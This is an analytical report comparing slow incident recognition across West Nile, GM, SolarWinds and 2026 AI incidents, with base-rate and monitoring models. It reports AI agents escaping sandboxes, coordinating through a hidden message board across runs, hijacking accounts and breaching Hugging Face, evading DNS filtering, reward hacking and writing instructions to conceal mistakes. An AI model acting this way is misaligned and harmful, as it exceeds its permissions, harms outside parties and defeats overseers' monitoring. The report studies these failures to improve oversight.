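On September 21 Connecticut's agricultural research station reported what seemed to be the same virus in a dead crow and in mosquitoes. Connecticut had kept up mosquito surveillance, but New York City had no monitoring of birds or mosquitoes for this kind of virus, according to *Serologic evidence for West Nile virus infection in birds* (2001). The station mistook the virus for St. Louis encephalitis. This second misidentification helped because it suggested that St. Louis encephalitis could kill a crow, which removed the main objection to linking the human and bird outbreaks.

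CDC then tested more widely. On September 23 it found that the birds had a West Nile-like virus and that samples from patients reacted strongly to West Nile virus.

| Date | Event | Days to September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-June | Veterinarian sees crows with nervous disorders | about 100 |
| August 12 | Flushing Hospital admits its first patient; Bronx Zoo sends dead birds to the state | 42 |
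| August 23 | Asnis telephones the city | 31 |
| September 3 | CDC announces St. Louis encephalitis | 20 |
| September 4 | City epidemiologist suggests a link with the birds | 19 |
| September 9 | McNamara telephones CDC | 14 |
| September 21 | Connecticut's findings bring the inquiries together | 2 |

CDC announced the virus in birds on September 24 and in people on September 27. Recognition came about 100 days after the first crows fell sick, but before August there was no known human illness to connect them with. The 31 days from Asnis's call are a better measure of how long the agencies took once they knew, or could easily have found out, that both people and birds were sick.

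Investigators might have identified the virus without the birds, but the bird investigation influenced even the work on human tissue. State officials, worried by their negative genetic tests, sent patients' brain tissue to Ian Lipkin, a researcher at the University of California at Irvine, after hearing that USDA had found a virus it could not identify in New York's birds. By September 24 Lipkin had found that the patients' virus was not St. Louis encephalitis and was closest to West Nile or Kunjin, an Australian relative. CDC cited such work when it objected that GAO's draft overstated the importance of the two investigations joining. However, Trock, Meade and colleagues (2001), in *West Nile virus outbreak among horses in New York State*, credit the virus from dead birds with making it possible to identify the cause in people and animals.

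### The right response to the wrong virus

The city began mosquito control on September 3, the day of the diagnosis. Its health commissioner had asked the emergency management office on September 2 to prepare, so the city was acting before the diagnosis was confirmed and before the correct one was made. Staff sprayed insecticide, cleared breeding sites and told people how to avoid bites. They extended this work citywide after confirming a case in Brooklyn on September 8.

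These measures suited both diseases. The same mosquito, *Culex pipiens*, carries both viruses, and neither disease had an effective antiviral treatment, so a correct diagnosis would not have given doctors one to use. The most important finding for containment was that mosquitoes were spreading the disease, and the evidence from patients' evenings outdoors and their backyards supported it whichever virus was responsible. If officials had settled on botulism, they would have been looking for contaminated food.

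The diagnosis did affect some of the advice. West Nile virus can also infect mosquitoes that bite during the day, so officials later warned people about those too. GAO did not consider the difference significant.

It is harder to say how many infections the campaign prevented. Most patients fell ill in August, before it started, and cooler weather was approaching, so the drop in cases does not by itself show that spraying worked. The prompt response was still reasonable given what officials knew.

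Duane Gubler, who directed the Fort Collins laboratory, attributed the slow identification to "tunnel vision" within CDC. Roehrig is more forgiving and calls the final identification "a formality". He is right about mosquito control, but the identification also made dead birds useful as a warning. *Dead Bird Clusters as an Early Warning System* tests this with reports from the following year. By June 17, 2000, people in and near Staten Island had reported 36 dead birds in a week, compared with the 19 expected from earlier reports. The city's first human patient that year, a Staten Island resident, fell ill 33 days later. The researchers found the cluster afterwards in a simulation, when they already knew that dead birds could be a sign of the virus. In the summer of 1999, a similar cluster might only have prompted another search for poison.

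## Why the signals were read as faults: the cases compared

Most of these delays began when somebody gave the first signal a reasonable label. Health officials in New York had a positive test for St. Louis encephalitis, and GM's engineers had a car that stalled when a knee touched the key. In the last column of the table, "unseen" means that nobody looked at the signal, "misread" means that somebody explained it wrongly, and "not acted on" means that a person or system read it correctly but the response went no further.

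| Case | First signal | First label | What changed the reading | Lag | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | April 20, 2026: a file on Artifactory | None known until June 27, then a hacking test | Credentials, an account and a hostname matched Hugging Face's evidence | 91 days; about 55 from the first sighting by staff | Unseen in April, not acted on in June, misread in July |
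| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026: correlated alerts | Low criticality, then a deliberate attacker | OpenAI got in touch on July 20 | 9 days to learn the source | Not acted on at first, then misread |
| Alibaba's training agent | Firewall alerts, date unknown | A wrong network rule or a break-in | The alerts coincided with particular training episodes | Unknown | Misread |
| Claude's quality, 2025 | Early August: users' complaints | Normal variation in feedback | Complaints persisted, and users' examples helped isolate three bugs | 8 to 30 days from each bug's start to its first fix | Misread |
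| Anthropic's hacking tests | January 2026: a transcript of an intrusion | None known | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | About 7 months for the January run | Unseen, then misread |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026: reported access by an OpenAI agent | None known | OpenAI reportedly found the access in August | 44 to 74 days | Unseen |
| SolarWinds | May 2020: odd traffic from a trial server | An intruder on the customer's system | FireEye took the software apart | 196 to 226 days | Misread |
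| GM's ignition switch | July 2004: a fatal crash with unopened airbags, when GM already knew the switch was weak | Stalling as a customer inconvenience | An engineer turned a key in a salvage yard | 7 years 10 months | Misread, then not acted on for 20 months |
| West Nile virus | August 23, 1999: a doctor's telephone call | St. Louis encephalitis | A virus from dead birds did not match | 31 days | Misread |

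Somebody misread the evidence at some stage in every case except the Medicare portal, where nobody seems to have looked at it. The lags are a poor basis for ranking the organisations, because OpenAI's lag starts with a file nobody had a reason to open, while the West Nile lag starts with a doctor asking for help.

More signals of the same kind rarely revealed the cause. GM had been collecting crash reports for years before an engineer felt how easily the key turned, and SolarWinds had two similar complaints on file before FireEye examined the code. At Alibaba and Anthropic, repeated signals made staff doubt their first explanation, but staff needed other records to find the right one.

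### Base rates and separate teams

Suppose that 1 alert in 1,000 belongs to a campaign (a series of connected attacks) and ordinary faults cause the rest. An analyst receives a kind of alert that campaigns are five times as likely as faults to produce. This raises the odds of a campaign from 1:999 to 5:999. The probability is still only about 0.5%, so an analyst who closes such alerts as ordinary faults will be right about 199 times in 200.

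If the analyst can join several alerts that would all have come from the same campaign, each one multiplies the odds by five again.

| Alerts joined | Odds of a campaign | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 to 999 | 38% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 999 | 76% |

Now suppose that four teams have one alert each. Every team calculates 0.5% and closes its ticket, and none of them has made a mistake. A meeting might not help if the teams share only their conclusions, because they will hear four times that the problem is almost certainly a fault. They have to share the alerts themselves. Deborah Asnis, the doctor in Queens, noticed the encephalitis cluster because she reviewed several patients together.

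The calculation assumes that, once the cause is known, one alert does not make another more likely. In practice, alerts often depend on each other. A full disk can slow a server, crash a program and interrupt a backup, producing four alerts from one ordinary fault. Suppose the first alert still multiplies the odds by five, but each of the other three multiplies them by only 1.5 because a fault that caused the first would probably have caused the rest. The odds are then about 17 to 999, and the probability is 1.7% instead of 38%. If the later alerts follow automatically from the first, the probability stays at 0.5%, its value after the first alert.

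In New York, each patient who tested positive for St. Louis encephalitis antibodies seemed to confirm that diagnosis. But antibodies against West Nile virus also produced a positive result, so more positive tests did almost nothing to distinguish the two viruses. Complaints about Claude were not independent of one another, since people who read online that a model has got worse may start to notice its mistakes.

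An analyst who looks for connections can make the opposite mistake and link unrelated alerts. A hundred alerts contain nearly four million different groups of four, and some will share a user, a machine or an hour of the day by chance. The 38% applies only if there was a reason to group those four alerts before anyone knew what they would show.

One very distinctive clue can replace several weak ones. A clue that is 625 times as likely to appear in a campaign as in a fault provides as much evidence as four ordinary alerts. This is why the name of OpenAI's server was so useful to Hugging Face's investigation, and why a rare web address could have linked the victims of the SolarWinds campaign.

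Base rates explain the first labels in most of the cases fairly well. They explain much less about GM after 2007, when its files contained a report in which a state trooper named the cause, or about OpenAI on June 27, when the on-call staff had already traced the activity to its source.

### Categories with no place for the event

Organisations sort problems into categories so that the right people handle them, which works badly when an event belongs to several categories at once. Raftari points out that Artifactory had acquired three roles at OpenAI: a supplier of software packages, a target for agents seeking higher privileges, and a memory shared by agents in separate runs. The people who maintained the package service would have noticed an outage, and security staff would have noticed a compromised server. But no team was clearly responsible for the shared memory that connected the runs,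 because nobody at OpenAI had meant to build it.

OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. If so, responders in May and June could not have had an established category for it. They still described the message board accurately on June 27, though a category might have helped them decide what to do about it.

The effect is easier to demonstrate in the older cases, where the records show problems going to people who lacked the fact needed to explain them. GM sent reports of stalling to committees that could weigh the price of a new key but had little reason to ask what else lost power. When the Bronx Zoo's pathologist offered her birds to the laboratory that could have identified West Nile virus, a section chief told her it was the wrong place for exotic birds.

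SolarWinds is a counterexample. Its plan had a severity score for a compromise affecting several customers, but staff could not assign that score without knowing there were other victims.

### Frames that absorb contrary facts

A frame is the working explanation that determines which facts responders look for and how they read them. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick studied how people arrive at such explanations, a process he called sensemaking. In a 1993 article, he examined a forest fire that killed thirteen men in Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. The firefighters who parachuted in expected a "10 o'clock fire", one that they could control by ten the next morning. Weick argued that they held on to this expectation as the evidence against it grew, until the fire was almost upon them.

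Weick thought that people usually look for an account plausible enough to let them carry on, because they have to act before an accurate one is available. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues later described the process in more detail in their data-frame theory. People form a frame, or working explanation, from a few facts, and then use it to guide their search for more. When a fact does not fit, they can question the frame, replace it, or preserve it by explaining the fact away. Preserving it is often right, because instruments fail, witnesses make mistakes, and a responder who abandoned an explanation at every odd detail would never finish an investigation.

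Any misreading is easy to attribute to a frame, so the theory needs a stricter test. A case should show that people saw a contrary fact and then explained it away.

West Nile meets this test because officials treated the bird deaths as a separate problem instead of a reason to doubt their diagnosis. SolarWinds also meets it, at least in the SEC's account, because SolarWinds staff traced the strange traffic to a component of their own product but still looked for an intruder on the customer's side. Anthropic's first explanation of its test incidents meets it too, because Anthropic blamed the test environment in a post that also described a model recognising a real company and carrying on.

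GM's investigators in 2012 are a more doubtful example. They thought the switch had not changed between model years because it had the same part number, so they relied on false evidence rather than explaining away a contrary fact.

At OpenAI, the responders who rebuilt Artifactory in July probably also had a frame, a compromised server, but the evidence they are known to have seen supported it. They had found a real flaw, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed after the rebuild. Other staff had seen the message board, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the July responders knew about it and dismissed it. Their frame may explain how they read the signals, but missing information explains it just as well.

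### A known source for the alert

Early on December 7, 1941, two US Army radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took the call was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry. The bombers were on their way, but the aircraft on the screen were Japanese and about to attack Pearl Harbor.

The responders at OpenAI on June 27 did better than that officer because they named the right source. But the alert was hard to interpret because a hacking test produces attack-like traffic all the time. If a port sweep is equally likely whether agents are attacking their assigned targets or have gone beyond them, the alert doesn't change the odds of a serious problem. Monitoring that works well elsewhere provides very little information in an environment where attacks are the normal work.

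The responders also knew something more informative, that agents were using Artifactory to reach other machines. They may have discounted this because it came with a familiar explanation, that test agents had gone online to look for answers. OpenAI writes that the vast majority of cheating by its agents involves finding answers on public websites or in the history of a software project, and that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. Staff who heard the explanation would have recognised a very common nuisance.

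Partial explanations can have the same effect. Many of the fatal crashes in GM's cars involved alcohol or misused seatbelts, which helped explain the deaths but not why the airbags hadn't deployed.

### Repairs that end the inquiry

A repair often ends an inquiry because it removes the signals that kept the inquiry going. In these cases, successful local repairs hid the larger pattern better than unsuccessful ones. Palo Alto Networks blocked a malicious download, isolated the server and believed it had dealt with a one-off incident. GM's stronger switch stopped the failures in newer cars, which later puzzled investigators trying to explain the failures in older ones.

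When a repair failed, people had a reason to look again. Complaints about Claude spiked the day after Anthropic reversed a faulty rollout. Alibaba's alerts kept returning, so the team stopped treating them as a conventional security incident. There are few cases, and a failed repair helps only if somebody notices that it failed. Agents at OpenAI were back online less than 47 hours after staff rebuilt the server, but nobody seems to have noticed their new messages, which they now wrote into folder names.

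The same repair can also work for more than one possible cause. Spraying against mosquitoes was the right response to both St. Louis encephalitis and West Nile virus, so a fall in cases could not have shown officials which disease was spreading.

FireEye could have stopped just as easily after dealing with the unfamiliar phone, but its staff kept looking for the way in.

### Normalisation of deviance

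The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had damaged some of them in ways the designers had not expected. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still enough margin and recommended flying again. They then came to expect the damage they had accepted, so worse damage on a later flight seemed like a small step. Challenger launched on a cold morning, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

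In "The Challenger Launch Decision" (1996), Vaughan argued that the staff had largely followed NASA's rules. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people accept an anomaly and that acceptance makes the next one easier to accept. Seeing the same problem many times is not enough to meet this definition.

GM comes closest to this pattern. Its staff opened six engineering inquiries into the switch in about five years, and a safety meeting in the summer of 2005 left the problem classified as a convenience issue. But GM's staff accepted much the same problem each time, without the gradual widening that Vaughan described.

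The evidence about OpenAI is suggestive. An employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before. Staff saw the message board in May, and on-call responders let a run continue in June. But the employee also said the company always tried to patch such escapes, which is different from deciding they are acceptable. Nobody has shown that the responders in June knew about the May sighting, let alone relied on it.

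A later review of one training run at OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, while the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data that they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Anyone who counted only the total would have seen little change. Staff discovered the rise afterwards, so they cannot have normalised it at the time.

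Lemieux and Abouzeid are similarly cautious and call normalisation a hypothesis, because a single episode at each organisation cannot show repeated acceptance and no published history of decisions is long enough to test it. Such a history would need to record earlier escapes, who reviewed them and whether the reviewers cited previous decisions as a reason not to intervene.

### OpenAI's seven weeks as an incubation period

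Lemieux and Abouzeid are more confident about Barry Turner's theory. They describe the seven weeks from the agents' first note on May 12 to the outage on July 4 as an incubation period, Turner's term for a time when warnings build up unrecognised. They identify late May, when an internal team saw the board, as the point where rules for escalating weak signals were missing.

OpenAI's account fits much of Turner's sequence, which begins with an organisation's accepted beliefs about its hazards and ends with people revising them. OpenAI writes that its old network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Such beliefs would have made notes between agents look harmless.

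The end date fits less well. In Turner's scheme, a precipitating event reveals what has built up. The outage revealed a compromised server, but the leaders of the response still did not understand the message board. Agents were soon using a new one. The July 20 discovery changed OpenAI's understanding of the events much more. If the incubation period ended then, it lasted almost ten weeks.

June 27 is also a problem for the theory because Turner excluded warnings that people understood and failed to act on. If the on-call staff understood that the board connected runs that were meant to be separate, they responded poorly to a warning they had recognised. If they saw the board but did not understand why it mattered, that episode still belongs to the incubation period. The published evidence does not show which is true.

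Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish three kinds of case: one that has the shape a theory describes, one that the theory explains at least as well as its rivals do, and one with evidence that the theory's cause was at work. They claim only the first for OpenAI's seven weeks. "Incubation" describes the period usefully, but it does not explain why a particular team said nothing or why the responders let the run continue.

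### The case that people understood enough

A simpler explanation is that people knew what was wrong and put other things first. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues this in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He summarises the story as "They raced ahead, anyway", blames greed and says that OpenAI should replace its management.

He relies on emails that The New York Times obtained, in which executives answered concerns about monitoring by saying that tests had to move quickly. The newspaper reports that employees had raised such concerns for months, and that the company either dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. The Times discloses in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit is little reason to doubt emails that its reporters saw.

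The article's other examples are harder to interpret. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them a reward. In September, a report from another group, the Objective-See Foundation, stalled until one of its researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. The Hacktron exchange suggests defensiveness, while the September delay looks more like bad triage, since the report progressed as soon as it reached people who could judge it.

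Pressure could have caused delay in two ways. It could have left OpenAI with too little monitoring, so that nobody saw the agents' first files and notes before late May. The emails support this fairly well. It could also have led responders to ignore something they knew to be dangerous, but there is no direct evidence of that. In July, staff took a shared service offline on the day they recognised a compromise, which suggests that the schedule did not always come first. But hacking tests resumed two days later, as one would expect from a company in a hurry.

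GM's records are better, and they show both pressure and misunderstanding. Engineers rejected changes to the switch because of cost. Anton Valukas, who led GM's investigation, attributed this to their failure to see the stalls as a safety defect. If he is right, pressure and misunderstanding reinforced each other, because people had less reason to question a non-safety label that kept costs down. By May 2012 GM knew about the airbag problem, so misunderstanding cannot explain most of the delay after that.

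West Nile shows that long misreadings also happen without commercial pressure, though such pressure may well make them worse. The officials had no product to release and every reason to find the cause quickly, yet they missed the connection for weeks. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen for the idea that people's efforts to be efficient gradually move work towards the limits of safety, without anyone deliberately choosing this.

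They also report that OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident. Those weaknesses could have come from pressure, misreading or poor communication.

### Hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, raised the main objection to all such comparisons in "Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision" (1962). American officials had many signals that Japan was preparing for war, including decoded diplomatic messages. They also had much of what she called noise, information that was irrelevant or pointed to other dangers, such as sabotage in Hawaii or an attack in Asia. Their problem before the attack was too much noise rather than too few signals, and the signals that mattered became easy to pick out only afterward.

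In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it was. In one, people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. They judged that outcome more likely than people who had not been told, even when it was false. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

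That last result suggests that people cannot remove hindsight just by deciding to ignore it, which is a problem for anyone who reviews an incident.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the site on May 13, 2026. He said catching this behaviour could have prevented the July intrusion. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the behaviour a "clear warning sign".

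The May experiment may have been a warning, but it was a much less clear one at the time. OpenAI reports that agents in the experiment had permission to use the internet through a controlled gateway, and that one of them visited Hugging Face to look for a missing file. Hugging Face is an ordinary place to look for data, so to see a problem, someone would have had to notice that the agent was using another person's login token or that the files were unusual. The researchers also found no evidence that the probing had led to a breach. Later reporting has made the early signals sound clearer than OpenAI's own account did. OpenAI wrote that they "could" have triggered an earlier response, which Reuters paraphrased as "should".

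The objection is weaker when people reached the right conclusion, or at least asked the right question, before the outcome was known. A Wisconsin trooper wrote in 2007 that the switch had prevented the airbags from opening. In June 2020, a SolarWinds employee worried that the company had missed other incidents like the one at the Justice Department. New York's epidemiologists asked about the dead birds the day after the wrong diagnosis.

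Even this evidence is selective, because investigators search the files for people who turned out to be right. Asnis also raised the possibility of botulism when she first called the city, and nobody blames the official who doubted it, because it wasn't botulism. A fair count would include all the worried messages that turned out to be unfounded.

### The missing ordinary cases

The choice of cases also introduces bias. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no negative cases, meaning comparable situations in which agents did not break the rules. The cases compared here have a similar weakness. Nearly all ended in harm, an embarrassing disclosure or both, so they cannot show how often a reasonable first label leads to a long delay.

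In the invented figures from the base-rate calculation, there would be about 200 alerts caused by faults for each alert of the same kind that belonged to a campaign. Staff would have labelled those 200 correctly, and they are missing from the cases compared here because nobody would have written a report about them. All the habits described above would be common in those correct decisions too. People rely on familiar sources, keep existing explanations and stop investigating after a repair because this usually works.

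A better comparison would include events similar to the long delays that staff recognised quickly. It could start with a few milder AI incidents. In an experiment at Anthropic that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, an agent declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave, and later agents that read the same shared notebook also declined. The usual measurements looked normal, and staff noticed after three days. At OpenAI, a monitor that covered 20% of samples took six weeks to catch a model writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

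Two incidents are too few to explain the difference between three days and six weeks, and they differ in many other ways. Explaining it would require a set of alerts that includes the ones staff correctly dismissed. The UK AI Security Institute published a similar count for agents' behaviour, reporting unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. None of the organisations compared here appears to have published such a count for its own staff's decisions.

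## Shortening the delay, and the cost of false alarms

Responders can act before they know what is wrong. New York sprayed against mosquitoes while it was still blaming the wrong virus, and a company can pause a test before it knows whether its agents are attacking somebody. It helps to decide on the pause separately from the diagnosis, which can take days. The case for a pause rests on rougher information about how likely a campaign of connected attacks is, and how the harm from a needless pause compares with the harm from carrying on.

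### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an alert belongs to a campaign, and let F be the cost of a needless pause, such as idle machines and late results. M is the added cost of failing to pause during a real campaign, which means the harm that a pause would have prevented. If a team pauses, it wastes F whenever the cause turns out to be a fault, so the average waste is (1 − p) × F. If it carries on, it loses M whenever there is a campaign, an average of p × M. Pausing is the cheaper policy when

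p × M > (1 − p) × F, or, rearranged, p > F / (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 300, the threshold for pausing is 1/301, or 0.33%. In the earlier base-rate example, the probability of a campaign after a single alert was 0.5%, so the team should pause even though a fault is 199 times as likely as a campaign. Over 200 such alerts, it would lose 199 units to needless pauses and save 300 on the one that mattered. The team can correctly record an alert as almost certainly a fault and still be right to stop the run.

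The answer is sensitive to M, which includes only the harm that the pause itself prevents. If pausing would avert half as much harm, M falls to 150, the threshold rises to 0.66%, and the same alert no longer justifies stopping. This matters for OpenAI's June 27 decision, because stopping that one evaluation would have prevented little harm by itself.

Responders should act at a lower probability when the action costs less. If cutting a run's network access costs a tenth as much as stopping the run and prevents the same harm, they should do it once the probability reaches 0.033%. GM's advice to lighten the key ring was a step of this kind.

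The formula also leaves room for disagreement about whose losses to count. OpenAI would have borne the losses from a needless pause in June, whereas Hugging Face bore much of the harm in July. A company that leaves other people's losses out of M will set its threshold too high, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Adding up weak signals

A team can also miss a pattern because no single day or week looks bad enough. The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page described in 1954 for factory inspection, deals with this by carrying part of each week's excess into the next. Suppose a company normally sees about two sandbox violations a week. It picks an allowance of 3, a little above normal, and updates a running score S each week:

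S = max(0, previous S + count − 3)

A quiet week lowers the score S, but never below zero, so a long calm period cannot offset a later rise. The team investigates when S goes above 5.

| Week | Violations | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 + 6 − 3 | 7: alarm |

A rule that reacted only to seven violations in one week would have stayed silent throughout.

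The chart reacts sooner than the single-week limit of seven and raises fewer false alarms. If violations are independent and average two a week (a Poisson distribution), the chart gives a false alarm about once every eight years, compared with about once every four for the single-week limit. If the average then doubles to four, the chart takes about six weeks to react, on average, and the single-week limit takes nine.

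Deciding what to count is difficult. At OpenAI, a note on a package server, a port sweep and an outage would probably have gone into separate tallies, and a chart of each would have shown very little. A chart of the total can also hide a change in severity, as in the OpenAI training run where unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. Weighting events by severity would help. Dividing by the number of runs would also help, because a lab that doubles its testing will see more violations even if its agents behave as before.

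*How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI tracks flags for misbehaviour across the steps of a training run and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions within a single agent's work. OpenAI published that post on July 20, 2026, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face. Neither kind of monitoring would necessarily combine weak signals from separate runs, which is where the signs of the message board were.

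### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced tighter monitoring on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and gave more detail in its technical report eight days later. Software reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and if it finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

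The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a strong reason to let an evaluation run. On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody had a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, tracing the port sweep to a hacking test would not have been enough to let it continue, because the sweep was real and the alert was therefore not a false positive. But the rule applies only if the alert counts as serious, and that judgement went wrong in June.

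OpenAI's answer is a set of severity triggers for agents' behaviour, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, which closely describes the message board. The company also says it will name the teams that must take part and specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because evaluations resumed on July 7 before OpenAI's incident leaders understood the board. In August, much of this had still only been promised, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished list of triggers.

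Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers training and evaluations involving tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion. OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra model after finding in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitors all training runs and has moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training.

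The new arrangements were tested in a real incident on September 20, when a research model in a training run found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the internet's address-lookup system) and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

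Recognition was very fast compared with the summer, when the unknown administrator accounts lasted almost nine days. But if the 30-minute deadline was counted from the alert, the run continued for about two hours past it. Published accounts do not explain why someone who had seen the alert after 18 minutes could not or did not stop the run sooner. The wider response was firmer. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

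One incident can show only that the monitor and the pager worked once. An agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment is also a fairly clear violation, so catching it is weaker evidence that staff would recognise something as odd as a polite note asking for a missing file.

### Would the monitoring have caught the July intrusion?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, adds that the company replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July tests.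 Nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of the replay.

The timing is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology. Agents first reached the internet after the server's rebuild at 00:06 UTC on July 8. An alert half an hour later would have come about 76 hours before the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 on July 11, which is much longer than "more than 30 hours" suggests. Thirty hours before the leak was 22:38 on July 9. By then agents had been online for nearly two days and had taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing platform.

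OpenAI may be counting from July 9, when an agent escaped its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine the sandbox ran on. But The Tribune also quotes the company as saying the warning would have left time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services". That statement fits an alert on July 8 much better, unless "external services" excludes services that agents had already used.

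Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test for a monitor. OpenAI's engineers knew what the agents had done, and the company says it used hindsight to improve its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If any of that work went into the live monitors, they were tested on the same incident that had been used to improve them. A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms, so software that paged the security team every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would pass.

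The larger uncertainty is whether the people who receive the page would act on it. OpenAI's responders also had a warning on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and they advised against stopping the run. The replay supports the claim that staff would have had a warning, but whether they would have used it depends on the 30-minute rule, and the September incident is the only public evidence about that.

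OpenAI has also tried to limit the damage from a slow response. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it cuts whole clusters of machines off from the internet. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Good containment reduces M in the threshold, so a missed alert does less damage.

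### Learning from other organisations' incidents

Shared records could help a responder who has seen only one odd event and doesn't know that others have seen it too. The best evidence for this comes from July 2026, when Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions within a day. Anthropic was acting on OpenAI's announcement, though, rather than on a shared database.

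A public database of AI incidents might not have recorded the early signals. According to the AI-generated label on one database entry, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), the outage is not an incident because it caused no harm as the database defines it. That standard is sensible for a record of harms, but it would have excluded the Artifactory outage of July 4, which led OpenAI to the administrator accounts.

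There is some evidence that shared records are of limited help. In May 2026 METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. OpenAI was one of four companies that gave METR information. The report appeared the same month that OpenAI's agents started their message board, but it did not lead the company to recognise what was happening. It may never have reached the people on call. Such records also rarely show how common a problem is. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that almost none of the incidents they collected come with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

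Aviation has the best-known system for sharing reports of events that caused no harm. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

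The system has collected more than two million reports and has produced many warnings about confusing charts, procedures and equipment. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and nobody compared the system with one that lacked confidential reports. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports can also mean that pilots have become more willing to send them.

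Copying this for AI would be difficult because there are so few leading developers. Removing the company's name from a report about 1,200 agents sharing a package server would do little to hide which company it came from. A neutral body could still receive such reports in confidence and tell other developers what to search for, much as a list of the attackers' web addresses could have helped the victims of the SolarWinds campaign.

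### AI-assisted triage

AI models can read far more logs than people can, but they may still miss what matters. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten computers that had each been through a realistic attack. Each model received a copy of the disk and the alerts from a security product, and had to work out what had happened and plan the repair. Other AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

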